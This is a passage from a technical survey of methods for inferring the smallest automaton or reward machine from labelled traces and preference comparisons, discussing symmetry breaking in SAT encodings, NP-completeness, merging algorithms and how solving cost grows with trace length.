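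Ulyantsev and colleagues measured this with labelled strings. They generated the strings from an automaton, flipped 1% or 2% of the labels, and searched for an automaton with one fewer state that was allowed to ignore that many labels. With 1% flipped, the solver took 257 seconds on average to show that no five-state automaton existed. For six states, it finished fewer than half of the 100 test cases within the 30-minute limit.

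Much of this work is repetition, because renumbering the states changes an automaton's description but not its behaviour. *DFAMiner* (2024) points out that if one version fails, the solver still has to prove that each renumbered version fails. If the start state is always number 1, there are (*k* − 1)! ways to number the other *k* − 1 states, so an automaton with ten states has 362,880 versions.

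### Numbering states in breadth-first order

Symmetry breaking avoids this by permitting only one numbering for each automaton. Ulyantsev and colleagues number the states in the order a breadth-first search finds them. The search starts at state 1 and follows its arrows in a fixed order of events, giving the next free number to each new state. It then does the same from state 2, state 3 and so on.

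In the three-state coffee automaton for final classes, *c* comes before *o* in the order of events. From "start", *c* leads to "has coffee", which becomes state 2, and *o* leads back to "start". From state 2, *c* changes nothing and *o* leads to "delivered", which becomes state 3. The rule excludes the version with the numbers 2 and 3 swapped from the search.

To express the rule in SAT, Ulyantsev and colleagues define the parent of a state as the lowest-numbered state with an arrow to it. The clauses then require that

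- every state except state 1 has a parent with a lower number than its own;
- the parent of state *j* + 1 never has a lower number than the parent of state *j*;
- if both have the same parent, the event that leads to *j* comes earlier in the order than the one that leads to *j* + 1. (If several events lead to a state, the earliest one counts.)

With two events, the rule leaves these numbers of structures:

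| States | All structures | Structures in breadth-first order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 729 | 216 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 5,248 |
| 5 | 9,765,625 | 160,675 |

The last column also leaves out every structure with a state that no trace can reach. The search doesn't need these structures, because the loop has already tried their reachable parts at a smaller size. For two states, this removes the four structures in which both arrows from state 1 lead back to state 1.

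With these clauses, the average time to exclude five states in the experiment above fell from 257 seconds to 12. Excluding six states took 110 seconds and excluding seven took 995. In a second experiment without wrong labels, Ulyantsev and colleagues compared the method with an older one that fixes the colours of a clique in advance. For automata with 13 states, the new method took 196 seconds on average and the old one 1,146. At 20 states, the new method took about 15 minutes, whereas the old one timed out on most problems from 14 states onwards.

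In *Efficient Symmetry Breaking for SAT-based Minimum DFA Inference*, Zakirzyanov, Morgado and colleagues cut the number of extra clauses from about *k*³ to about *k*²|Σ|. They also added limits that follow from the numbering. With two events, for example, state 1 can be the parent of only states 2 and 3. Their program solved 95 of 100 random problems with 30 states in under ten minutes each, but only 12 of 100 with 36 states. Each problem had 50 labelled strings per state.

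The numbering clauses involve only transitions, so they can be added unchanged to any of the comparison encodings. The running times may differ, though, because a label fixes whether one state accepts, while a comparison only relates two states or two sums.

### When binary search helps

A learner can use binary search instead of counting up, halving the range of possible sizes at each step, as Xu and colleagues suggest for reward machines. This requires an upper limit, which Zakirzyanov and colleagues propose to take from a fast merging method. If merging produces a 32-state automaton and the minimum is 20 states, binary search needs five solver calls, compared with twenty for counting up.

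The saving in time is usually smaller than that, because both methods must prove that 19 states are too few. In the experiment with wrong labels, each extra state multiplied the time for an "unsatisfiable" result by about nine. This rate is rough, since the larger problems also had more strings, but if it held, excluding all sizes up to 18 together would take about an eighth as long as excluding 19. Binary search also tries sizes above the minimum, which have larger formulas.

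Binary search is more useful than counting up when the learner may run out of time. It starts with an automaton that fits, found by merging, and each successful solver call finds a smaller one. If the solver times out, the user still has a working automaton and a range for the minimum, such as 15 to 20 states. If a learner that counts up times out at 15 states, the user knows that 14 are too few but has no automaton.

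### NP-completeness

Rahmani and Fu proved in 2025 that fitting a preference automaton with at most *k* states is NP-complete, so the problem remains hard whatever order the learner tries the sizes in. The learner can check a proposed automaton in time proportional to the total length of the traces, by running both traces of each comparison through it and looking at the classes of the two final states. Finding an automaton that fits is at least as hard as DFA identification.

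The coffee errand shows why. Suppose *co* is labelled a success and ε, *o* and *oc* are labelled failures. Rahmani and Fu replace the labels with comparisons in which *co* beats each of the other three, and those three are equal to one another. The two problems then have solutions of the same sizes:

- Given a DFA that fits the labels, put its accepting states in a high class and its rejecting states in a low one. The result fits the comparisons.
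- Given a preference automaton that fits the comparisons, all the successes end in one class, because they are equal, and all the failures end in a lower one. Call the states in the successes' class accepting and all others rejecting. The result is a DFA that fits the labels.

The paper compares every pair of labelled traces, but it would be enough to link the successes in one chain of ties, link the failures in another, and add a single preference between a success and a failure. This takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* labelled traces, so the problem can be hard even with few comparisons.

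Finding an automaton that is nearly the smallest is also hard in the worst case. Lauffer and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method can approximate the size of the smallest DFA, and Ulyantsev and colleagues add that this holds for any polynomial bound. Replacing labels with comparisons does not change the smallest size, so this limit also applies to preference automata.

### Sums are hard too

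Rahmani and Fu compare only final classes, and their proof does not apply to sums without changes. Under an undiscounted sum, the automaton from the introduction fits the six coffee comparisons with two states, but the smallest DFA for the labels has three. A fast method for sums could therefore find the two-state automaton without helping us find the smallest DFA.

One extra event repairs the proof. The following argument does not come from a published paper. Add an event *i*, for "inspection", and for each labelled trace *x* compare *xi* with *x*. If *x* is a success, *xi* is better, and if *x* is a failure, the two are equal. Suppose *x* has *m* events and ends in state *u*. Then

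*G*(*xi*) − *G*(*x*) = γᵐ*r*(*u*, *i*),

so the verdict depends only on whether an inspection in state *u* has a positive reward or none.

To turn a DFA that fits the labels into a reward automaton that fits the comparisons, we keep its arrows and give a reward of 1 for an inspection in an accepting state and 0 for everything else. Conversely, we can turn a reward automaton that fits the comparisons into a DFA of the same size that fits the labels by making a state accepting if an inspection there has a positive reward. In the coffee example, *coi* beats *co*, the other three inspections change nothing, and the smallest reward automaton now has three states, like the DFA.

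The argument works with or without discounting. It also works when rewards are on states and there are both successes and failures. In that case, an inspection leads from every accepting state to a state with reward 1, and from every rejecting state to a state with reward 0. The problem for sums is therefore at least as hard as DFA identification. It is also in NP, because given the transitions, a linear program can find suitable rewards, or show that none exist, in polynomial time.

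NP-completeness describes the worst case. The solver can be fast on particular data, and some data allow a method that is always fast.

### Merging instead of solving

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm is such a method. It merges nodes of the prefix tree, and one merger can force others. If both nodes have a branch for event *a*, the merged node would have two, so the algorithm also merges the nodes at the ends of these branches, and continues down the tree. If this joins nodes of different classes, the algorithm undoes the first merger and all those it forced.

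In the paper's running example, a four-state automaton records whether a trace contains an even or odd number of *a*'s and of *b*'s. The class is blue if both numbers are even, green if both are odd, and orange otherwise. The teacher prefers blue and green to orange, and cannot compare blue with green. The data produce a tree with 15 nodes, and the algorithm begins like this:

| Attempted merger | What it forces | Result |
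|---|---|---|
| *a* with ε | *aa* joins them | rejected, since *a* is orange and *aa* is blue |
| *b* with ε | *ba* with *a* | rejected, since *ba* is green and *a* is orange |
| *b* with *a* | *ba* with *aa* | rejected, since *ba* is green and *aa* is blue |
| *aa* with ε | *aab* with *b*, *aabb* with *bb* | accepted |

At the end, four groups of nodes remain, one for each state of the true automaton. The run took 0.07 seconds on average. In general, running time grows at most as the cube of the total trace length plus the cube of the number of comparisons.

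The algorithm never tries other combinations of mergers, so it needs data that prevent early mistakes. Rahmani and Fu call such data characteristic. To define the term, take the shortest trace that leads to each state of the true automaton (using alphabetical order to break ties), and extend each of these traces by every possible event. The data are characteristic if

- the empty trace and all the extended traces occur as beginnings of traces in the data, so that every arrow appears;
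- whenever a shortest trace and an extended trace lead to different states, the data contain both with some common continuation, and the recorded verdicts show that the two results are not equal;
- at least one trace in the data ends in each state;
- every tie and every preference between traces in the data follows from the recorded verdicts.

The shortest traces to the coffee automaton's three states are ε, *c* and *co*, so the data must include traces that begin with *cc*, *coc* and *coo*. The coffee comparisons include none of these, which leaves no evidence about where three of the arrows lead.

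Rahmani and Fu prove that with characteristic data, their algorithm returns the smallest automaton for the teacher's whole ordering. The question about *k* states is then easy to answer. This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, because the theorem covers only characteristic data. A user generally cannot check whether the data are characteristic, since the conditions refer to the true automaton.

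### Results for the bee robot

Rahmani and Fu tested the algorithm on their robot bee example. They generated random sets of 50 to 700 traces, ten sets of each size, and took the verdicts from the true automaton. In one experiment, they compared each trace with a third of the others, and in another with half. The table shows how many of the ten sets were characteristic, how many led to the correct automaton, and the running time in seconds.

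| Traces | Characteristic (a third) | Correct (a third) | Time (a third) | Characteristic (half) | Correct (half) | Time (half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 3 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 0.55 | 9 | 9 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | 2.2 | 7 | 7 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 500 | 4 | 4 | 10.3 | 9 | 9 | 15.8 |
| 600 | 8 | 8 | 18.6 | 9 | 9 | 25.2 |
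| 700 | 8 | 9 | 29.3 | 10 | 10 | 40.4 |

The algorithm sometimes succeeds without characteristic data. At 100 traces, none of the sets was characteristic, but three in each experiment still led to the correct automaton. Each row covers only ten sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

Comparing each trace with a larger share of the others helped more than adding traces. With 200 traces, each compared with half of the others, nine of the ten results were correct. With 500 traces, each compared with a third of the others, four were correct, even though this used about four times as many comparisons. In the first experiment, every set of 300 or more traces that failed to qualify did so because some ties or preferences did not follow from the recorded verdicts. Missing ties can lead the algorithm to produce an automaton with too many states, as in the coffee example.

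A solver does not need the missing ties, so it might find the correct automaton from fewer comparisons, but Rahmani and Fu did not run one on these data. The extra comparisons reduce computation, but they could take a human teacher many hours. Comparing each of 200 traces with half of the others takes about 10,000 comparisons, or 28 hours at ten seconds each.

Merging remains attractive when the data are plentiful and the automaton is large. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes earlier work on a related problem that used merging instead of a solver in order to scale, and accepted small automata instead of minimal ones. Merging can also be combined with a solver. The merged automaton fits the data even when they are not characteristic, so its size is an upper limit for the binary search. If there are no "incomparable" verdicts, this limit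 also holds for undiscounted sums with rewards on arrows, because the classes can be converted into such rewards without adding a state.

### Smallest for the data, smallest for the teacher

An automaton can be the smallest that fits the data and still mispredict the teacher's next verdict. Suppose a teacher wants exactly one coffee and considers two or more worse than none. The only event is *c*. The table shows the smallest number of states after each verdict, and how many different transition structures of that size fit.

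| Verdicts so far | Final class: states | Final class: structures | Undiscounted sum: states | Undiscounted sum: structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* beats ε | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| also, ε beats *cc* | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| also, *cc* equals *ccc* | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After the first verdict, two final-class automata tie for smallest. In one, the second coffee leads back to the start, so *cc* equals ε. In the other, it changes nothing, so *cc* equals *c*. Under the sum, the smallest automaton has a single state with a positive reward for coffee, so *cc* ranks above *c*. All three place *cc* too high, since the teacher ranks it below ε.

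The smallest automaton for the teacher's whole ordering fits every correct verdict, so the smallest automaton for the data can have fewer states but never more. New verdicts can raise the minimum but not lower it. An "unsatisfiable" result for two states therefore means that the teacher's ordering needs at least three, if the verdicts and the reading are right. A three-state solution is provisional, because new verdicts may require more states. Rahmani and Fu likewise note that a "yes" for *k* states does not show that the true automaton has at most *k*.

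More data of the same kind cannot close this gap completely. After the last row of the table, only one three-state automaton fits under the final-class reading, and it describes the teacher correctly. But a teacher who also loved having exactly four coffees would have given the same three verdicts. To exclude such teachers, the learner needs either an equivalence query or a known limit on the number of states.

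When data are scarce, more than one smallest automaton often fits them. Ulyantsev and colleagues looked for every smallest DFA that fitted a set of labelled strings. After each solution, they added a clause that forbade its combination of arrows and ran the solver again. They treated DFAs as the same if they differed only in arrows that no string used. The table shows how many of 100 random problems had more than one solution.

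| States in the true automaton | 5 strings per state | 10 strings per state | 25 strings per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 31 | 14 |
| 8 | 91 | 36 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 43 | 12 |
| 12 | 100 | 52 | 8 |

The same method can list the transition structures that fit a set of comparisons, although each structure may still allow many rewards. If more than one structure fits, the solver's first answer was partly arbitrary, and the user can ask the teacher to compare two traces that the candidates rank differently.

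### Why the smallest is still a good guess

Proposing the smallest automaton each time limits how often a learner can be wrong. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) rely on this for a simulated treatment task in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*. An agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid, and a patient's symptoms start to decline only after the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. The agent doesn't know the sequence, but some changes in the symptoms can occur only before this switch and others only after it. The agent begins with a one-state automaton in which the switch never happens. Whenever an episode contradicts the current automaton, the agent runs the loop again, starting from one state.

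The proof that this succeeds starts from the fact that the true automaton fits all the evidence, so no proposal is larger than it. Each contradiction permanently rules out the current proposal, and there are only finitely many automata up to the true size, so the proposals must eventually stop changing. The final one is correct wherever the agent can check it, provided that episodes are long enough and every error has some chance of showing up. Without the preference for small automata, the agent could keep proposing ever larger ones. In the experiments, the method found the correct automaton in this task and in a traffic simulation.

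The same reasoning applies to a teacher who compares final classes and answers each wrong proposal with a pair of traces that the proposal misranks. There are finitely many ways to connect and rank a given number of states, so the learner eventually reaches the teacher's ordering.

When rewards are summed, there are still finitely many transition structures but infinitely many possible rewards. Suppose the teacher's automaton has one state, with reward √2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and the solver proposes only fractions. If it proposes 7/5 for *a* and 1 for *b*, five *a*'s tie with seven *b*'s, but the teacher prefers the *a*'s. Every other fraction fails on some similar pair, so the learner can keep correcting the reward forever, even though it had the right number of states from the start.

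The number of states is also only one measure of simplicity. Lauffer and colleagues used demonstrations of a grid task in which an agent must reach one tile, avoid another and, after touching a third, visit a fourth before finishing. An earlier method that searched for a single small DFA had found one that allowed a move the task forbids. Lauffer and colleagues instead searched for several small DFAs that must all accept, and recovered the task exactly in a similar time.

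## How cost grows with trace length

The search takes more computation when traces are long, even if the automaton stays small. The encoding for a fixed number of states follows every trace event by event, so each event adds variables and clauses. Their number is easy to calculate, but the solver's running time is much harder to predict.

### The size of the formula

Suppose the data contain *m* pairs of traces with *T* events each. The prefix tree has a root and at most one node for each event, so at most 2*mT* + 1 nodes. The encoding has *k* Boolean variables for each node, one for each state the prefix could end in. It also has *k*² clauses for each branch, because the rule "if *s*(*p*, *i*) and *d*(*i*, *e*, *j*), then *s*(*pe*, *j*)" applies to every pair of states *i* and *j*. The table gives the numbers for 100 pairs of 50-event traces and five states.

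| Part of the encoding | In general | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2*mT* + 1 | 10,001 |
| State variables | *k*(2*mT* + 1) | 50,005 |
| Clauses that follow the transitions | 2*mTk*² | 250,000 |
| Conditional equations for the returns | 2*mTk* | 50,000 |
| Verdicts | *m* | 100 |

Doubling the trace length roughly doubles every number except the last. For each branch, the full encoding in Ulyantsev and colleagues adds *k*² clauses that determine the transition from the states at both ends. This brings the total to about 500,000, but growth is still linear in *T*.

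The comparison verdicts add few clauses. Shah and colleagues use the same kind of tree, and with five states their acceptance condition needs 20 clauses per comparison. For 100 comparisons, that is 2,000 clauses, less than 1% of the number needed to follow the traces.

The number of states matters more than the trace length because the number of clauses grows with the square of the number of states. With 100 states, the same tree would need 100 million clauses. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) cites earlier work in which formulas with hundreds of colours and over 100 million clauses were too big for a SAT solver.

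Traces that begin alike need fewer nodes. How much this helps depends on where the traces come from:

| The 100 pairs | Nodes | Clauses that follow the transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 10,001 | 250,000 |
| All traces share their first 20 events | 6,021 | 150,500 |
| The two traces in each pair share their first 45 events | 5,501 | 137,500 |
| All 100 comparisons use the same 20 traces | 1,001 | 25,000 |

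Chance overlaps between traces shrink the tree much less than reusing the same traces in many comparisons. With two possible events, 200 traces must overlap near the root, because there are only 128 different beginnings of length seven. But the tree can still have 8,855 nodes, just 11% fewer than without sharing.

For labelled traces, a learner can also share endings. In an example from *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, *aaa* and *aab* can share a node because both are successes and no trace extends either one. *DFAMiner* builds a compact graph with shared endings in linear time if the traces are in alphabetical order. Sharing endings is harder when the data compare returns, because each node then has a running total and two paths with different totals cannot share a node.

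### Why size does not predict solving time

Solving time does not follow the same simple rule. A learner could solve a linear program for every transition structure. The number of structures does not depend on *T*, so for a fixed number of states and events, the total time would grow only polynomially with trace length. But five states and four events already allow 5²⁰ structures, about 95 trillion. A solver avoids checking most of them by learning from conflicts, and how many it avoids depends on the data.

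Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, learned automata from logs of hardware and software. A log of 259 events took 2,250 seconds, while a log of 447 events took 249 seconds. The shorter log's automaton had seven states and the longer log's had four, which probably explains much of the difference.

*Regular Model Checking Revisited* (Lin and Rümmer, 2020) reports that SAT-based learners typically find automata with at most 10 to 20 states. Learners based on L* can find automata with hundreds of states within minutes, but they need a teacher to answer their queries. Lin and Rümmer also name the number of event labels as a bottleneck. A long trace from a small automaton with few event labels may therefore be easier to fit than a short trace from a large one.

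### One verdict for many steps

A teacher gives one verdict per pair, however long the traces are. With three possible answers, 100 verdicts carry at most 158 bits of information. The solver must relate this information to 1,000 steps if each trace has five events, and to 10,000 steps if each has 50.

Each verdict on a pair of 50-event traces compares two sums of 50 rewards. With five states and four events there are only 20 rewards, but the solver can't determine which ones appear in the sums until it has chosen the transitions. It can rarely reject a partial choice, because the remaining steps might still give the preferred trace the higher total. A conflict, when the solver finds one, may depend on all 20 transitions, and the resulting clause then excludes only one of the 95 trillion structures.

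Long traces can also hide the pattern the learner needs to find. Suppose a teacher prefers a 50-event run with ten coffee deliveries to one with five, and the agent visits the office only to deliver coffee. A one-state automaton that gives a reward of 1 for every office visit fits this preference. The much shorter comparison of *co* with *oc* rules out every one-state automaton under the undiscounted sum.

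These difficulties disappear if the learner knows the transitions, because longer traces then change only the counts. The example has 20 unknown rewards and 100 inequalities, whether the traces have 50 events or 5,000.

A learner can use this to keep the traces out of the SAT formula, which then needs only the 100 *d* variables. A separate program counts the arrows for each candidate, checks whether any rewards fit, and returns a new clause if none do. Lin and Rümmer describe similar loops and stress that a good clause should exclude many similar candidates. With long traces, each clause may exclude very few, so the learner may need many rounds even though the formula starts small.

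### Large fractions and small rewards

Discounting makes exact arithmetic harder on longer traces. The reward at position *t* has weight γᵗ⁻¹, which gets smaller along the trace but takes more digits to write exactly. For γ = 0.9, the weight of the 50th event is 9⁴⁹/10⁴⁹, a fraction with a 47-digit numerator and a 50-digit denominator.

| γ | Weight of event 50 | Digits in its denominator | Weight of event 200 | Digits in its denominator |
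|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 15 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.0057 | 50 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 99 | 0.14 | 399 |

With γ = 0.99, late rewards still matter, but the fractions are the longest. The number of clauses grows linearly with *T*, while the total number of digits in the weights grows roughly as *T*². For γ = 0.9, the denominators of the first 50 weights have 1,275 digits in total, and those of the first 100 have 5,050. Hsiung and colleagues use exact fractions in Quintic, so their solver has to handle numbers like these on long traces.

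A change of variables keeps the large powers out of the formula. For a prefix *p* with *m* events, let *H*(*p*) = *G*(*p*)/γᵐ. The condition for the return then becomes

γ*H*(*pe*) = *H*(*p*) + *r*(*i*, *e*),

which contains γ but none of its higher powers. Two traces of equal length have the same order under *H* as under *G*. If their lengths differ, the comparison needs one power of γ, for the difference in length. The solver may still create long fractions when it combines the equations, so this makes the formula shorter but not necessarily faster to solve.

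Solvers that round their numbers can lose late rewards entirely. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and two traces differ only in their last event. Their returns can differ by at most 0.011 if the traces have 50 events, and by less than a millionth if they have 139 or more. A mixed-integer solver that treats such small differences as zero could wrongly report that no automaton of a given size fits.

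The learner could cut off late rewards when discounting makes them small, but this can change the verdict if the two returns are close. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all the events after the 50th add at most 0.9⁵⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.052, to a return. Cutting both traces after the 50th event preserves the verdict if their returns differ by more than this bound. The learner is given only verdicts, not returns, so it cannot determine which pairs meet this condition.

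### Leaving out events that change nothing

In many tasks, most steps produce no event of interest and get the empty label. If this label never changes the automaton's state and has no reward, the learner can delete it from the traces. A run of 50 steps with six events then becomes a six-event trace. With discounting, the learner must still record each event's original position, because the weight of its reward depends on that position.

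Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, measured how removing such labels affects the running time of a learner that sees the rewards. On a 25 by 25 grid, with 10,000 traces averaging 225 steps, their method took 4,175 seconds with the labels removed and 65,728 seconds, about 16 times as long, with them left in. With 1,000 traces, it took 412 seconds with the labels removed, but had not finished after 48 hours with them left in.

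A learner can also shorten runs of the same label if it knows that immediately repeating an event never changes the automaton's state. The trace *AAABC* then ends in the same state as *ABC*. When Shehab and colleagues used this condition in the patrol task described earlier, the whole procedure became orders of magnitude faster. Some of the time was saved in solving, but much more was saved in writing the constraints.

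With compared sums, the learner cannot just delete the repeats, because they may have rewards. Suppose a trace contains *n* copies of *e* in a row, and the first takes the automaton from state *i* to state *j*. Without discounting, together they contribute

*r*(*i*, *e*) + (*n* − 1)*r*(*j*, *e*).

The learner can therefore replace the *n* branches with one if it keeps this total. With discounting, *n* − 1 becomes γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹, and the whole expression is multiplied by the weight of the first copy.

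The two-state coffee automaton meets the condition, since a second coffee leaves it in "has coffee" and a second office visit leaves it in "no coffee". A teacher who wants exactly one coffee does not meet the condition under the final-class reading. If the learner shortens *cc* to *c*, the verdict "ε beats *cc*" becomes "ε beats *c*", which contradicts "*c* beats ε", and adding states cannot remove the contradiction.

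### Comparing segments

The teacher could also compare short segments instead of whole runs. For 100 pairs of five-event segments, the encoding needs 25,000 clauses rather than 250,000 to follow the transitions. But a segment from the middle of a run might not begin in the automaton's start state.

The encoding can leave the starting state open. If *p* is the first node of a segment, exactly one of *s*(*p*, 1), …, *s*(*p*, *k*) must be true, and the solver chooses which. With five states, each pair has 25 possible combinations of starting states, and the verdict has to hold for only one of them.

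Some comparisons can be fitted only if segments may start in different states. Suppose two segments each consist of a single office visit, but the agent has coffee in only one of them, and the teacher prefers that one. If both segments had to start in state 1, they would earn the same reward, and no automaton could fit the preference. With open starting states, an automaton can fit it but needs at least two states.

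The same freedom can hide the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher first prefers *a* to *b* and later *b* to *a*, a two-state automaton can fit both preferences by starting the two comparisons in different states. A cycle of preferences between segments therefore no longer proves that the teacher made an error.

One way to limit this is to compare two continuations of the same run. Both start from the same unknown state, so there are five possible starting states to consider instead of 25 possible pairs. Another is to keep the earlier events but use them only to determine the starting state, leaving their rewards out of the comparison. The solver must then follow the long trace again. Segments also bring back the problem that people may judge a stretch of behaviour by where it leads as well as by its rewards.

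Jeppu and colleagues used open starting states to learn from their logs. They moved a window of three events along each log and kept one copy of each distinct window. They then searched for the smallest automaton that could produce every window from some state, and ruled out automata that allowed two-event sequences missing from the log. The table compares this method with using the whole log. Times are in seconds unless marked otherwise.

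| System | States | Length of log | Whole log | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB slot | 4 | 39 | 14.1 | 9 |
| USB attachment | 7 | 259 | 2,249.5 | 915.4 |
| Counter | 4 | 447 | 249.1 | 95.9 |
| Serial port | 6 | 2,076 | 23,590.5 | 60.2 |
| Linux kernel | 8 | 20,165 | over 16 hours | 516.3 |
| Integrator | 3 | 32,768 | over 16 hours | 3,495.6 |

These searches started at the final number of states, so the times do not include ruling out smaller automata. *DeepSynth* (2019), which uses the same method to divide reinforcement-learning tasks into stages, describes the growth in running time as linear with windows and exponential without them.

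Splitting traces into windows would probably help less with comparisons than with logs. Windows can be taken from a log without extra work, and repeated windows need no extra constraints. With comparisons, the teacher would have to judge the segments separately, because a verdict on two whole runs does not determine how their parts compare.

### Choosing short questions

A learner that chooses its own questions can often avoid long traces. Suppose two candidate automata, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ states, disagree about a pair of traces under the final-class reading. If the two automata pass through the same combination of states twice while reading one of the traces, the learner can delete the events in between, and both automata will still end in the same states. Repeating this for both traces leaves at most *n*₁*n*₂ − 1 events in each. Two five-state candidates that disagree about any pair of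 traces therefore disagree about a pair with at most 24 events in each trace.

In a real environment, the agent may be unable to produce the shortened trace. Corazza and colleagues allow for this by also recording the environment's state. They show that if two reward machines give different rewards on some possible trace, the machines also differ on a possible trace no longer than the number of environment states multiplied by the number of states in each machine. For an office grid with 108 cells and two two-state machines, the limit is 432 events. This is a worst case, and many disagreements will show up much sooner.

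The argument fails for compared sums, because the deleted events may have rewards. Some differences between rewards appear only in longer traces, as in the earlier example with a reward ratio of √2.

The active learner of Shehab and colleagues, which uses an expert's behaviour instead of comparisons, can save time by choosing its data well. On the patrol task, using every history of up to nine steps took about 7,159 seconds of solver time. The active version started with all histories of up to six steps, which took 2,350 seconds, then extended selected histories one step at a time, querying up to 250 pairs at each length.

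Increasing the trace length from six steps to 13 added only about 67 seconds of solver time, but finding the pairs took another 1,128 seconds. When the active version compared 200 candidates at a time, it found the correct automaton by step 13 in about 97% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 candidates at that length. Most of the saving comes from avoiding the set of possible histories, which grows exponentially with their length.

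### Measured running times

In August 2025, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of learning from observed rewards. Their own method merges prefix-tree nodes whose recorded outputs agree. The other two were an integer program and a statistical method based on hidden Markov models. All three ran on an Intel Core i7-9750H processor, and times are in seconds.

| Grid | Task stages | Traces | Average length | Merging | Integer program | Hidden Markov model |
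|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 104.0 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 | about 5,500 | over 6,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 | timed out | timed out |

From the first grid to the second, the total number of recorded steps increased by a factor of about 8.5. The merging method took three times as long, and the integer program about 1,000 times as long. Longer traces may explain part of the slowdown, but the grid, the task and the number of traces also changed, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of length.

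We can't infer from the 3.9 seconds how fast a learner could be with compared sums, because Wu and colleagues check whether two nodes may merge by looking at their recorded rewards, and a comparison of two returns doesn't give the reward at any single node. Their method also guarantees the smallest automaton only if the traces cover every transition and contain enough evidence to tell the states apart. Under the final-class reading, merging is possible with comparisons, as in Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, but their published times vary the number of traces rather than the length. Hsiung and colleagues report Quintic's solver times by automaton, not by trace length.

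No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how learning from comparisons slows as traces get longer. Such a test would need to change only the trace length and keep the automaton, the events and the number of pairs fixed. It should also report the times for "unsatisfiable" results separately, since those are the results that prove an automaton minimal.
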